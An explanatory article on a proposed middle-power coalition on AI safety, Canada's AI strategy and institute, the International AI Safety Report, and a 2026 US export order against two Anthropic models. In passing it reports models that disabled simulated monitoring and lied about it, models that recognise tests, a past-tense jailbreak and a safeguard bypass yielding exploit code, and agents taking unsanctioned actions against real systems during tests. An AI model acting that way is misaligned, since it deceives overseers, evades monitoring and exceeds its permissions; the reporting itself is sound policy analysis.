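# A middle-power coalition on AI safety, and whether Canada could lead it

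## The Ottawa meeting of June 2026 and the report it discussed

A middle-power coalition on AI safety is a proposed alliance of countries, without the United States or China, that would jointly set guardrails for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These guardrails are rules, tests and technical limits meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable systems are based in the United States or China. Other governments have little direct influence over these companies but have to deal with the consequences of their work, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or a changing job market. Supporters of a coalition believe that these governments could gain influence by acting together, and some want Canada to lead.

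Governments have discussed the dangers of advanced AI at summits in Bletchley Park, England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and Delhi (February 2026). The leaders at Bletchley Park asked for a scientific assessment of the technology, which became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and its second edition came out in February 2026. On 16 June 2026, policy specialists met in Ottawa to discuss that edition, and several argued there for a middle-power coalition.

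### Middle powers, frontier models and safety institutes

In diplomacy, a middle power is a country with significant economic or diplomatic influence that is not a superpower. International relations scholars have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual criteria: material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and whether a government describes its own country as a middle power.

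Writers on AI policy use "middle power" more narrowly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht applied it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth requirement because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no company that trains frontier models but has some influence over how those models reach users. That influence may come from a large market, rules that neighbours copy, or a seat in international negotiations. Such a government has to regulate models built by foreign companies, and it cannot license or tax those companies.

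A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and analysing images. To decide which countries host a frontier developer, Schwab and colleagues used the threshold in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to published estimates as of 30 July 2026, no company headquartered in France or Canada had reached that threshold. Schwab and colleagues still call the two countries boundary cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release their own general-purpose models.

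A fixed threshold like this quickly becomes outdated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If the leading models used exactly 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one year, then two years later the leaders would be using 25 times as much computing power as a company that had only just reached that threshold. Mistral or Cohere could therefore cross the Californian threshold and still be far behind the frontier. Cost is a major reason for the gap. Bengio and colleagues estimated that a frontier training run already cost about $500 million in computing resources alone, and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

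The other institution that matters to the proposal is the safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom has one, now called the AI Security Institute, and so does Canada. The American one sits within NIST, the US standards agency. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary re-established it as CAISI, an abbreviation it shares with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Ten founding members set up an international network of these institutes, and their mission statement, published by NIST, describes it as a forum for technical expertise. The institutes measure and advise, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its own findings. Linking the existing institutes would therefore not be enough to give countries authority over AI companies.

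### The meeting at the British High Commission

The Ottawa meeting took place at the British High Commission, the United Kingdom's embassy in Canada. The guests came from various AI policy organisations with ties to government. The only public account of what they said is *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, an article published later that week by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. BetaKit attended under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it, so the article identifies the speakers only as "an AI policy advisor" or "a policy advocate".

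Bengio opened the meeting by video call, and his remarks were the only ones exempt from the rule against naming speakers. He said countries like Canada could gain a great deal from the AI race, but could also lose a great deal if people used advanced systems unsafely, maliciously, or "to dominate us economically". He called safety "the only way that we can truly reap the benefits of AI" and wanted Canada and its allies to keep shaping a safer course for the technology. BetaKit quoted nothing from him about a new authority over AI companies, an idea that came from people the rule keeps anonymous.

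Put in order, their argument had four steps:

1. The United States and China are in an arms race over AI and have no interest in adding guardrails.
2. No middle power has the weight to restrain AI development alone.
3. Middle powers acting together could create an influential new authority over AI companies, separate from both superpowers.
4. Canada might lead it.

The claim about the race is partly right. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and that a government may hesitate to impose safety measures if it suspects that others will not. But "no interest" is an overstatement, because China published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025 and California passed Senate Bill 53 the same year. BetaKit also noted that the US government had halted the release of an Anthropic model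 the week before the article appeared.

The speakers were blunt about the weakness of any single middle power. One policy adviser imagined Prime Minister Mark Carney calling for a pause in the development of AI capabilities and predicted that "nothing would happen". The adviser said Canada did not have the right chips to make such a statement and needed a coalition to get them. The whole proposal rests on the inference that a coalition would have leverage Canada lacks alone, and this needs more support than it got in Ottawa. Ten countries without a frontier developer would still lack one after forming a coalition. Together they would have a larger market, more public money to spend on AI services and more votes in international bodies, but someone has to show that companies or superpowers would change course to keep access to these. BetaKit did not report any speaker showing this. Nor did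 anyone in its account say what the new authority could forbid, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues set out at length, doubts that middle powers have this weight at all. He points to the European Union, the largest market that has tried to regulate general-purpose models. Its AI Act has met repeated delays, and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He adds that no international instrument can bind a US federal government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He concludes that middle powers would do better to govern how people and firms use AI models within their borders. Schwab and colleagues partly agree. They think individual middle powers cannot write binding treaties that constrain the frontier companies, but can build the practical mechanisms around such treaties.

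The adviser in Ottawa had something similar in mind when talking about particular tasks. The adviser said middle powers could point out the dilemmas that come with ever more powerful models and form safety mechanisms against "real lasting harm". Neither task requires the power over companies that an authority would need, so the two ambitions should be kept separate when judging whether a coalition has succeeded.

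The case for Canada leading the coalition was the least developed part of the argument. The discussion drew on Carney's speech at Davos earlier in the year, in which he called on middle powers to work together, but the same adviser complained that little of substance had followed. In the week of the meeting, Carney also reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, which is hard to reconcile with the plan under discussion in Ottawa. There are other candidates to lead the coalition. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, published in October 2026, argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

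A policy advocate told the meeting, after a recent trip to California, that a number of people working on frontier models at companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were "very concerned" about the speed of development. According to the advocate, these employees did not regard the American government as "a reliable, good-faith actor" and wanted middle powers to step in.

If many of them do think so, a coalition would have allies inside the companies it hoped to restrain. The story is good evidence that someone at the meeting believed the staff would welcome middle powers, but it does very little to show that they would. The claim passed from unnamed employees to an unnamed advocate, and then to a reporter who could not identify the source. Nobody gave a number, a job title or a date. People who agree to talk to a visiting advocate of AI safety are more likely than their colleagues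 to share the advocate's worries, and the advocate had an obvious interest in the answer. Employees also do not set company policy, and that same week the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were calling for a coalition under American leadership.

### Who stands behind the Safety Report

The report discussed in Ottawa is, to an unusual degree, a joint British and Canadian production. The United Kingdom commissioned it from Bengio as host of the Bletchley summit, and also supplies the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home (UK government, 2025). For the second edition, the secretariat staff came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Quebec AI institute with which Bengio is affiliated. Mona Nemer, Canada's Chief Science Advisor, holds the country's seat on the advisory panel, according to the July 2025 list of members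 on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page.

Bengio led a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed in all. The writers had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, also nominated members. Panel members gave technical feedback and did not endorse any policy, so nominating one did not commit a government to anything. The report itself makes no policy recommendations.

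The United States nominated nobody to the panel listed in the report's second edition, though in January 2025 the UK government had named it, with France and China, among the more than 30 countries behind the mandate for the first. Bengio said at publication that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Their reasons are unclear. Only the government withdrew; writers from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities worked on the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

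The membership list is somewhat encouraging for advocates of a coalition, because it shows that a broad group of countries will cooperate on the science of AI risk after the United States has stepped back. But China stayed in, so this is not the group the Ottawa speakers wanted, and nominating a scientist requires little commitment from a government.

### What it found

Bengio and colleagues describe AI capabilities that were rising fast and unevenly. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of six problems. The same generation of systems could fail to count the objects in a picture. The report also tracks AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a computer with little supervision. By late 2025 agents could complete, 80 per cent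 of the time, software jobs that take a human professional about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That job length had been doubling roughly every seven months for six years, and at that pace it would exceed five hours after two more years. Bengio and colleagues did not promise that the pace would hold. They set out four scenarios for 2030, drawn up with the OECD, that range from stagnation to systems as capable as people at most mental work.

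The evidence of harm varied considerably between dangers and was strongest for cyberattacks. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of a break-in, with people intervening only at critical decisions. Even so, Bengio and colleagues could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall, because better detection also increases the number of recorded attacks.

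Biological weapons are harder to study, because testing whether AI helps someone make one could be illegal. Researchers instead use harmless tasks that require similar skills. On one test of troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the experts. Trials comparing novices using AI with novices using only the internet have had mixed results. A recent one found that AI helped substantially, while earlier ones, with small samples and older models, found little or no benefit. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make such a weapon.

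Bengio and colleagues also discuss loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. They name three conditions for it. The systems must be able to undermine control, they must tend to do so, and people must deploy them where they can do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or financial systems. Experts disagree sharply about the odds, with some taking human extinction seriously and others dismissing it. The evidence at the time came from laboratories. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

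### The gaps in risk management

According to BetaKit's one-line summary of the Safety Report, gaps in risk management could lead to harm as capabilities improve. These gaps are specific failings that the coalition would have to fix.

Developers examine a model for dangerous capabilities before release, but the results of this pre-deployment testing do not reliably predict what the model will do once millions of people use it. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, so that a high score reflects memory. A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. And nobody can think of every use in advance. For example, researchers have got round safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

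Outsiders also know much less than the companies do. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and they keep internal models that are more capable than any the public can use, so a government that relies on published information is always assessing older models.

In 2025 twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Most of these contain if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the company will tighten security and restrict access before going further. The weakness is that each company chooses which risks to cover and sets its own thresholds, usually without the numerical limits that are normal in aviation or nuclear power. There is no standard outside audit, and no established way for anyone else to check a developer's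 judgement that a risk is acceptable before the model is released. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary promises, and they consider the first binding laws, in the European Union, South Korea and California, too new to assess.

Governments also face what the report calls the evidence dilemma. If they pass a law too early, they may entrench a useless measure, but if they wait for proof, the law may come after the damage. Major legislation takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month.

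These findings support the premises of a middle-power coalition. American developers produced 64.5 per cent of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 per cent, and Bengio and colleagues observe that a system may cause harm outside the country where it was built. They add that without strong international coordination, companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest. They also list the drawbacks of coordination: slow negotiations, less national freedom of action, and fewer chances to try out different rules. They leave open which international arrangements would be worth those drawbacks. The people in the Ottawa meeting reached their own answer, but nothing in the Safety Report commits its writers, or the governments that nominated experts, to it.

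### What the rest of 2026 overtook

The report uses evidence published before December 2025, which was more than six months old when the Ottawa group met. The chapters on capability are the most out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not carry out projects of several days alone or solve mathematical problems that need new insight. Neither limit still holds. AI systems have since proved long-standing open conjectures, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, far longer than the half-hour figure.

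The account of cyberattacks and loss of control is also out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system conducting a real attack from start to finish, and that early signs of AI systems evading oversight came from particular laboratory settings. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. The events happened outside any simulation, during the testing that governments rely on to find out whether a model is dangerous. They did not meet the Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

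## Canada's claim to lead: its doctrine, its strategy and its means

The Ottawa speakers took their doctrine from Prime Minister Mark Carney, who had called on middle powers to work together in a January 2026 speech. Twelve days before the Ottawa meeting, his government published a national AI strategy. In both the speech and the strategy, Canada claims a leading role, but mostly in reducing dependence on American technology. Only a small part of the strategy concerns restraining the companies that build frontier models, and the speech doesn't address it.

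### Carney's argument at Davos

In *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum, Carney (2026) described a "rupture" in the world order. For decades, he said, countries like Canada had prospered under international rules they knew were partly fictional, because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. Canada went along because American power supplied open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security. In his view, that bargain no longer works. Great powers now use tariffs, financial systems and supply chains to coerce smaller countries, and governments that comply in the hope of being left alone will not be.

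Carney wanted middle powers to share the cost of independence rather than each become self-sufficient, because he thought a "world of fortresses" would be poorer and more fragile. His central point was that a middle power negotiating alone with a dominant state has to take what that state offers, and that middle powers end up competing with each other to be the most accommodating.

He called the method "variable geometry", which means forming a different coalition for each issue with whichever countries share enough interests and values to act on it, even if they disagree on others. Canada supports Ukraine through one such group. It is forming buyers' clubs for critical minerals through the G7, and it wants to link the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the European Union into a trading bloc of 1.5 billion people.

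Carney gave AI one sentence in this list. He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the dominant states and the few companies that own very large cloud data centres. He was talking about dependence and did not mention dangerous capabilities, testing or guardrails, so the people who cited the speech in Ottawa were extending it to AI safety.

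The buyers' club model does not extend easily from minerals to AI. A minerals club can pay for new mines in other countries, but an AI club would find hardly any comparable models outside the United States and China. Its members would have to build their own supplier or bargain using access to their markets.

Bengio had made a case closer to the Ottawa proposal three months before Davos. He said Canada was "too small by itself to have an influence" and should join other democracies in both regulating and building AI (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*). He wanted companies to disclose their systems' capabilities, training data and risks. He doubted that regulators had the expertise to police the most advanced models, so he proposed that independent auditors or insurers assess them. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke on the same stage shortly afterwards and repeated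 that he would not bring back the previous government's AI bill.

### The AI law Canada did not pass

Canada published the world's first national AI strategy in 2017 and has changed course several times since, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (November 2026). In 2022 the government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have imposed duties on "high-impact" AI systems across the economy. David Lametti, a former justice minister who now represents Canada at the United Nations, called the bill "edging more towards the European model".

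The bill left the criteria for a high-impact system to later regulations, so nobody could tell from the text which systems it would cover. Critics called it vague and said the government had drafted it without enough public consultation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the government tabled the bill, and in late 2023 ministers proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. The bill had still not passed in January 2025, when the government prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and any government bill that had not become law.

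After the bill died, a later government could have tabled it again, but Solomon chose not to. He told Hemmadi's audience in Montreal that the United States and China saw any regulation as a constraint on their security and industry, that critics found the European model too stifling, and that Canadian businesses had to stay competitive. In an interview that paNOW carried in December 2025, he placed Canada in a "sweet spot" between European over-regulation and the approach of the two superpowers.

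The Council on Foreign Relations divides the policy that followed into three tracks: building AI capacity under Canadian control, legislating against specific harms, and joining coalitions on particular issues. This approach is a reasonable response to a technology that changed greatly while Parliament was discussing it, but it left Canada without a general AI law to offer other countries as a model.

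### What "AI for All" promises

Carney launched the new strategy in Toronto on 4 June 2026. Djuric (2026), in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, reported it as an attempt to lead the middle powers in building "sovereign AI", capacity that no foreign government or company can cut off. The full text, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, arranges the plans under six pillars:

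1. protecting Canadians and their democracy
2. teaching people to use AI
3. spreading AI through businesses and public services
4. building computing infrastructure under Canadian control
5. helping Canadian AI companies grow
6. forming partnerships and alliances abroad

Most of this is about getting Canadians to use AI. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used it to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent by 2034. One obstacle is distrust: half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and in one international study Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. The government reasons that people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous, so it puts safety first. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics question this reasoning, including the assumption that teaching people about AI will make them trust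 it.

The reasoning also affects which dangers get attention. If safety policy is meant to reassure users, it makes sense to start with what they encounter, such as deepfakes, chatbots that talk to children, and misuse of personal data, and the strategy has measures against all of these. On frontier models, the government promises to work with developers and other countries to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. It also plans a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. None of these measures would oblige a frontier developer to test a model or delay a release.

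The binding parts are in separate bills. In June the government introduced a safe social media act, which would restrict social media for children under 16 and place legal duties on AI chatbots. On 15 June, the day before the Ottawa meeting, Solomon tabled a privacy bill with rules on children's data, automated decisions and the deletion of deepfakes. A single new regulator would enforce both. Solomon described the bills that afternoon to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (*Evidence Number 045*, 2026). At the meeting, Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois member, asked whether he would introduce an AI bill like the one that had died. Solomon answered with targets for jobs and business adoption. Asked again about oversight, he pointed to the social media and privacy bills.

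Canada has strict rules for its own civil service. Federal departments must assess the impact of automated decision systems, notify the people affected and give reasons for decisions. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* praises these rules because they are public and open to review, and recommends the Canadian approach to other states. But the paper finds that the strategy relies on private companies to comply voluntarily, with no clear oversight authority and no specific means of enforcement. Companies may cooperate while the public is watching and stop when competition gets harder. If Parliament passes the two bills, the regulator they propose would fill part of that gap, but only for privacy and online safety.

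The strategy's spending follows the same priorities. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* puts the total at more than C$2 billion, counting both new and already announced measures. The largest items include C$700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing, C$500 million for a fund that can take stakes in Canadian AI firms, and C$500 million for regional programmes. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million. At the hearing, the Conservative member Raquel Dancho put the total at C$2.3 billion and the institute's share at about 2 per cent. She also asked why cybersecurity had no pillar of its own, and Solomon referred her to a separate defence strategy.

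The government counts 20 foreign economic and defence partnerships signed in a year, 11 of which cover AI. It names Germany as its anchor partner, through the Sovereign Technology Alliance of February 2026, and also lists Britain, France, the European Union, Finland, Norway, Japan, Australia, India and three Gulf states. It calls Canada "uniquely positioned to lead" an alliance of democracies that would pool research, talent, compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI) and purchasing power. The main purpose is to give members an alternative to American suppliers, but they would also agree on standards for evaluating AI, which could be useful to a safety coalition. Ste-Marie pointed out that the strategy does not mention harmonising rules with Europe or an international treaty, although Canada sponsored a draft UN resolution to that effect in 2024. Solomon replied by describing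 the alliance with Germany and the merger that alliance had helped bring about between Cohere, a Canadian developer, and the German company Aleph Alpha.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal innovation department, is the most relevant body in Ottawa for a coalition on guardrails. The government announced it on 12 November 2024, together with a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation (Brooks 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). According to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page, its purpose is to advance the science of AI safety with foreign partners so that governments can understand and act on the risks. Those risks range from fraud and impersonation to systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight".

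The OECD lists three core activities for Canada's AI safety institute: evaluating advanced models, developing evaluation methods, and coordinating with institutes abroad. Like most of its foreign counterparts, the institute can advise but has no authority to demand a model from a company or stop a release. When it opened, a senior official told The Logic that Ottawa had not decided whether it would try to assess systems before release. In its 2026 strategy, the government promises "transparent evaluations of AI models" but still does not specify when they would take place. An evaluation after release can be useful, but it comes too late to keep a dangerous model off the market.

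Much of the institute's visible work has been joint research. In July 2025, it and CIFAR joined a British-led project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The Government of Canada (2025) presented this as a partnership between the two countries. That November, CIFAR launched research networks on AI-generated evidence in court cases and on inequality between languages. The institute's own first publication was a blog post on good practice in safety and model evaluation.

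The institute's original budget was C$50 million over five years, according to a Government of Canada *Question Period Note*. The strategy adds another C$50 million, which Solomon described as doubling the budget. The total, about US$70 million, is roughly one-seventh of what Bengio and colleagues estimated the computing for a single frontier training run costs. An institute can test frontier models without training its own, but it has to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the companies and buy enough computing power to run long tests on every major release.

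The institute's most concrete task so far followed a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's behaviour eight months earlier, but the company had not escalated the case. Solomon told the Commons committee that he had summoned OpenAI's senior team to Ottawa, spoken to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and demanded that the company review other past incidents with the institute. In June the institute was still working on its assessment. The episode suggests that a government without a frontier AI law can get some cooperation from a large American company after a tragedy on its territory. It is weaker evidence that such a government could get the same cooperation in ordinary times, since Solomon mentioned no law that obliged OpenAI to agree.

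### Public compute and one private data centre

The strategy acknowledges that Canada's AI data centres and cloud services are largely foreign-owned, that almost all its specialised chips come from abroad, and that Canadian researchers train their models on foreign platforms. The government has already committed more than C$2 billion to AI computing capacity. It plans a public supercomputer, which Solomon priced at a billion dollars, and is negotiating with companies to build large data centres under Canadian control.

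Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, the Council on Foreign Relations reports, which is six and a half times the C$2 billion that the federal government had committed to AI compute. Lametti said that the "real digital divide" lies between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one, so Canada is not unusual in being outspent. But the gap means that publicly funded compute cannot by itself make Canada independent. The Council adds that capacity Canada owns is harder for outsiders to restrict, but will be smaller and probably more expensive than capacity rented from large American companies.

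In its plans for electricity, the government expects Canadian businesses to need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The partnerships it is negotiating would supply 850 megawatts by then, about 15 per cent, and could grow to 2.3 gigawatts later. The government accepts that large American cloud companies will provide much of the rest. A Meta data centre in Alberta brings jobs and tax revenue, but the company controls what runs on it.

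Ownership matters for legal reasons too. Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative on the Commons committee, asked Solomon how he would protect personal data held on American clouds, which the US CLOUD Act can allow American authorities to demand. He replied that companies would have to complete privacy impact assessments. The assessments would make companies consider the risk, but they would not exempt an American company from an order under American law.

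### Does Canada have the standing to lead?

The strongest argument for Canada is its science. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much of the work that modern AI depends on, and all three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio matters most for a safety coalition, because governments that disagree about regulation still nominate experts to the Safety Report he chairs.

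Carney went further in September 2026 when, standing beside the French president, he named France, Canada, China and the United States as the four countries at the forefront of AI. *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) quotes Sean Mullin, a former adviser in the prime minister's office, as saying that China and the United States were "in a league of their own" and that there was a good argument for placing Canada and France in the next tier. Mullin's ranking is closer to the truth. The strategy calls Cohere one of a handful of frontier companies in the world, but Cohere had not reached the computing threshold that Schwab and colleagues used to define a frontier developer.

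Canada's research has also not given it control over the industry. American companies have often been the first to make products from Canadian discoveries, and according to the government, nearly 70 per cent of start-ups led by Canadians have their headquarters outside Canada. Forster cites a Stanford University report that put private AI investment in 2025 at US$286 billion in the United States and US$4.3 billion in Canada. Private investment is an imperfect guide to ability, because China attracted only US$12.4 billion and its models have become competitive with American ones, but Canada has had no comparable success.

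Canada's diplomatic ties are a more practical asset. Canada agreed to cooperate on AI with Norway in February 2026 and with Finland in the spring. The *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) included a plan to explore frontier models with safety as a founding design principle. Canada also has an agreement with Australia's safety institute and renewed its AI security partnership with Britain in October. These ties would help Canada call a meeting, but would not necessarily make it the leader. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched an international call for control of frontier AI in September.

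Energy looks like the best source of bargaining power. More than 83 per cent of Canada's electricity comes from renewable and other low-emission sources, and the cold climate makes data centres cheaper to cool. Companies that need both might accept conditions in return. But Canada has little spare power, and the government thinks the country must double its electricity infrastructure by 2050. Solomon also told the committee that the provinces, not Ottawa, decide who gets electricity. The federal government can attach conditions to data centres it supports with public money, but without Alberta's help it could not offer Meta the province's power in exchange for a safety commitment.

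Despite these assets, Canada is vulnerable to pressure from the United States. Carney said at Davos that countries earn the right to take principled stands by reducing their vulnerability to retaliation, but Canada is in a trade war with the United States, its largest trading partner, and relies on American companies for most advanced AI. In the spring of 2026, Solomon had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing. He told the Senate of Canada that he and his officials had met with the company, and Canada got access. But Just Security reports that the US government has also used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to block Mythos for foreign users, so Canada's access depends on Washington as well as the company.

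The missing law is a different kind of weakness, because Ottawa could pass one without anyone's permission. Until it does, Canada will find it harder to persuade other countries to accept binding rules on frontier models, or the new authority over AI companies that the Ottawa speakers imagined. The lack of a law matters less for a coalition that only shares test results or research, for which Canada already has the scientists and contacts.

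### "Alongside our partners"

The question of Canada's leadership became more pressing on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Solomon answered the next day that regulatory and technical solutions existed. According to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026), he cited the privacy legislation and a new regulator with "the power to hold these big companies to account". But Coxon had warned about companies losing control of their own systems, which a privacy regulator would have little to do with.

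Carney then said it would be sensible to have a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. That board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies to agree on standards for banks and markets. It cannot compel members to adopt those standards, so it relies on peer pressure and national regulators. On 22 September Solomon said that he had discussed a similar board for AI with his G7 counterparts, and that it would evaluate models before release, as The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This is the Canadian government's most specific proposal for frontier safety so far. But if the new board worked the same way as the Financial Stability Board, a country without its own regulator for frontier models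 would have nobody to enforce the board's findings.

A day later, a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada was taking a leadership role in these efforts. According to the Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026), he replied that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to legislation at home, including the proposed rules on chatbots. He claimed a "very leading" role in one respect, the C$150 million that Canada was investing in Bengio's efforts to build safer AI, which is three times what the strategy adds to the budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The investment may produce valuable research, but it doesn't commit Canada or any other country to a rule.

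The plan for the board also extended beyond middle powers. Solomon had taken it to the G7, which includes the United States, and had raised AI safety with members of the G20, which includes China.

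## The American alternative: the G7 summit at Evian and a US-led coalition

Three months before Solomon's talks with his counterparts, the G7 leaders discussed common AI standards at their summit in Evian, France. The summit ran from 15 to 17 June 2026 and overlapped with the Ottawa meeting. On its last day, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly called for a US-led coalition. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models.

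### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the cyber-defence programme through which Canada had negotiated access to Mythos in the spring.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans, because it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real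 time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The public had been using Fable for three days, so this was closer to a product recall than to the halted release BetaKit described.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order removed a model from the market for something attackers could already do with others.

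Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated for more than two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable's users regained access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time.

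The company also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious ways of bypassing those safeguards, and to provide computing power for government tests. Anthropic suggested that this cooperation could become a template for global coordination, but it made none of these promises to allied governments.

### The legal basis

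Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

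Lutnick said officials feared that Anthropic's models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order also covered a hospital in Toronto and a bank in London. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

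Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the source code or the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to regulate such use, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

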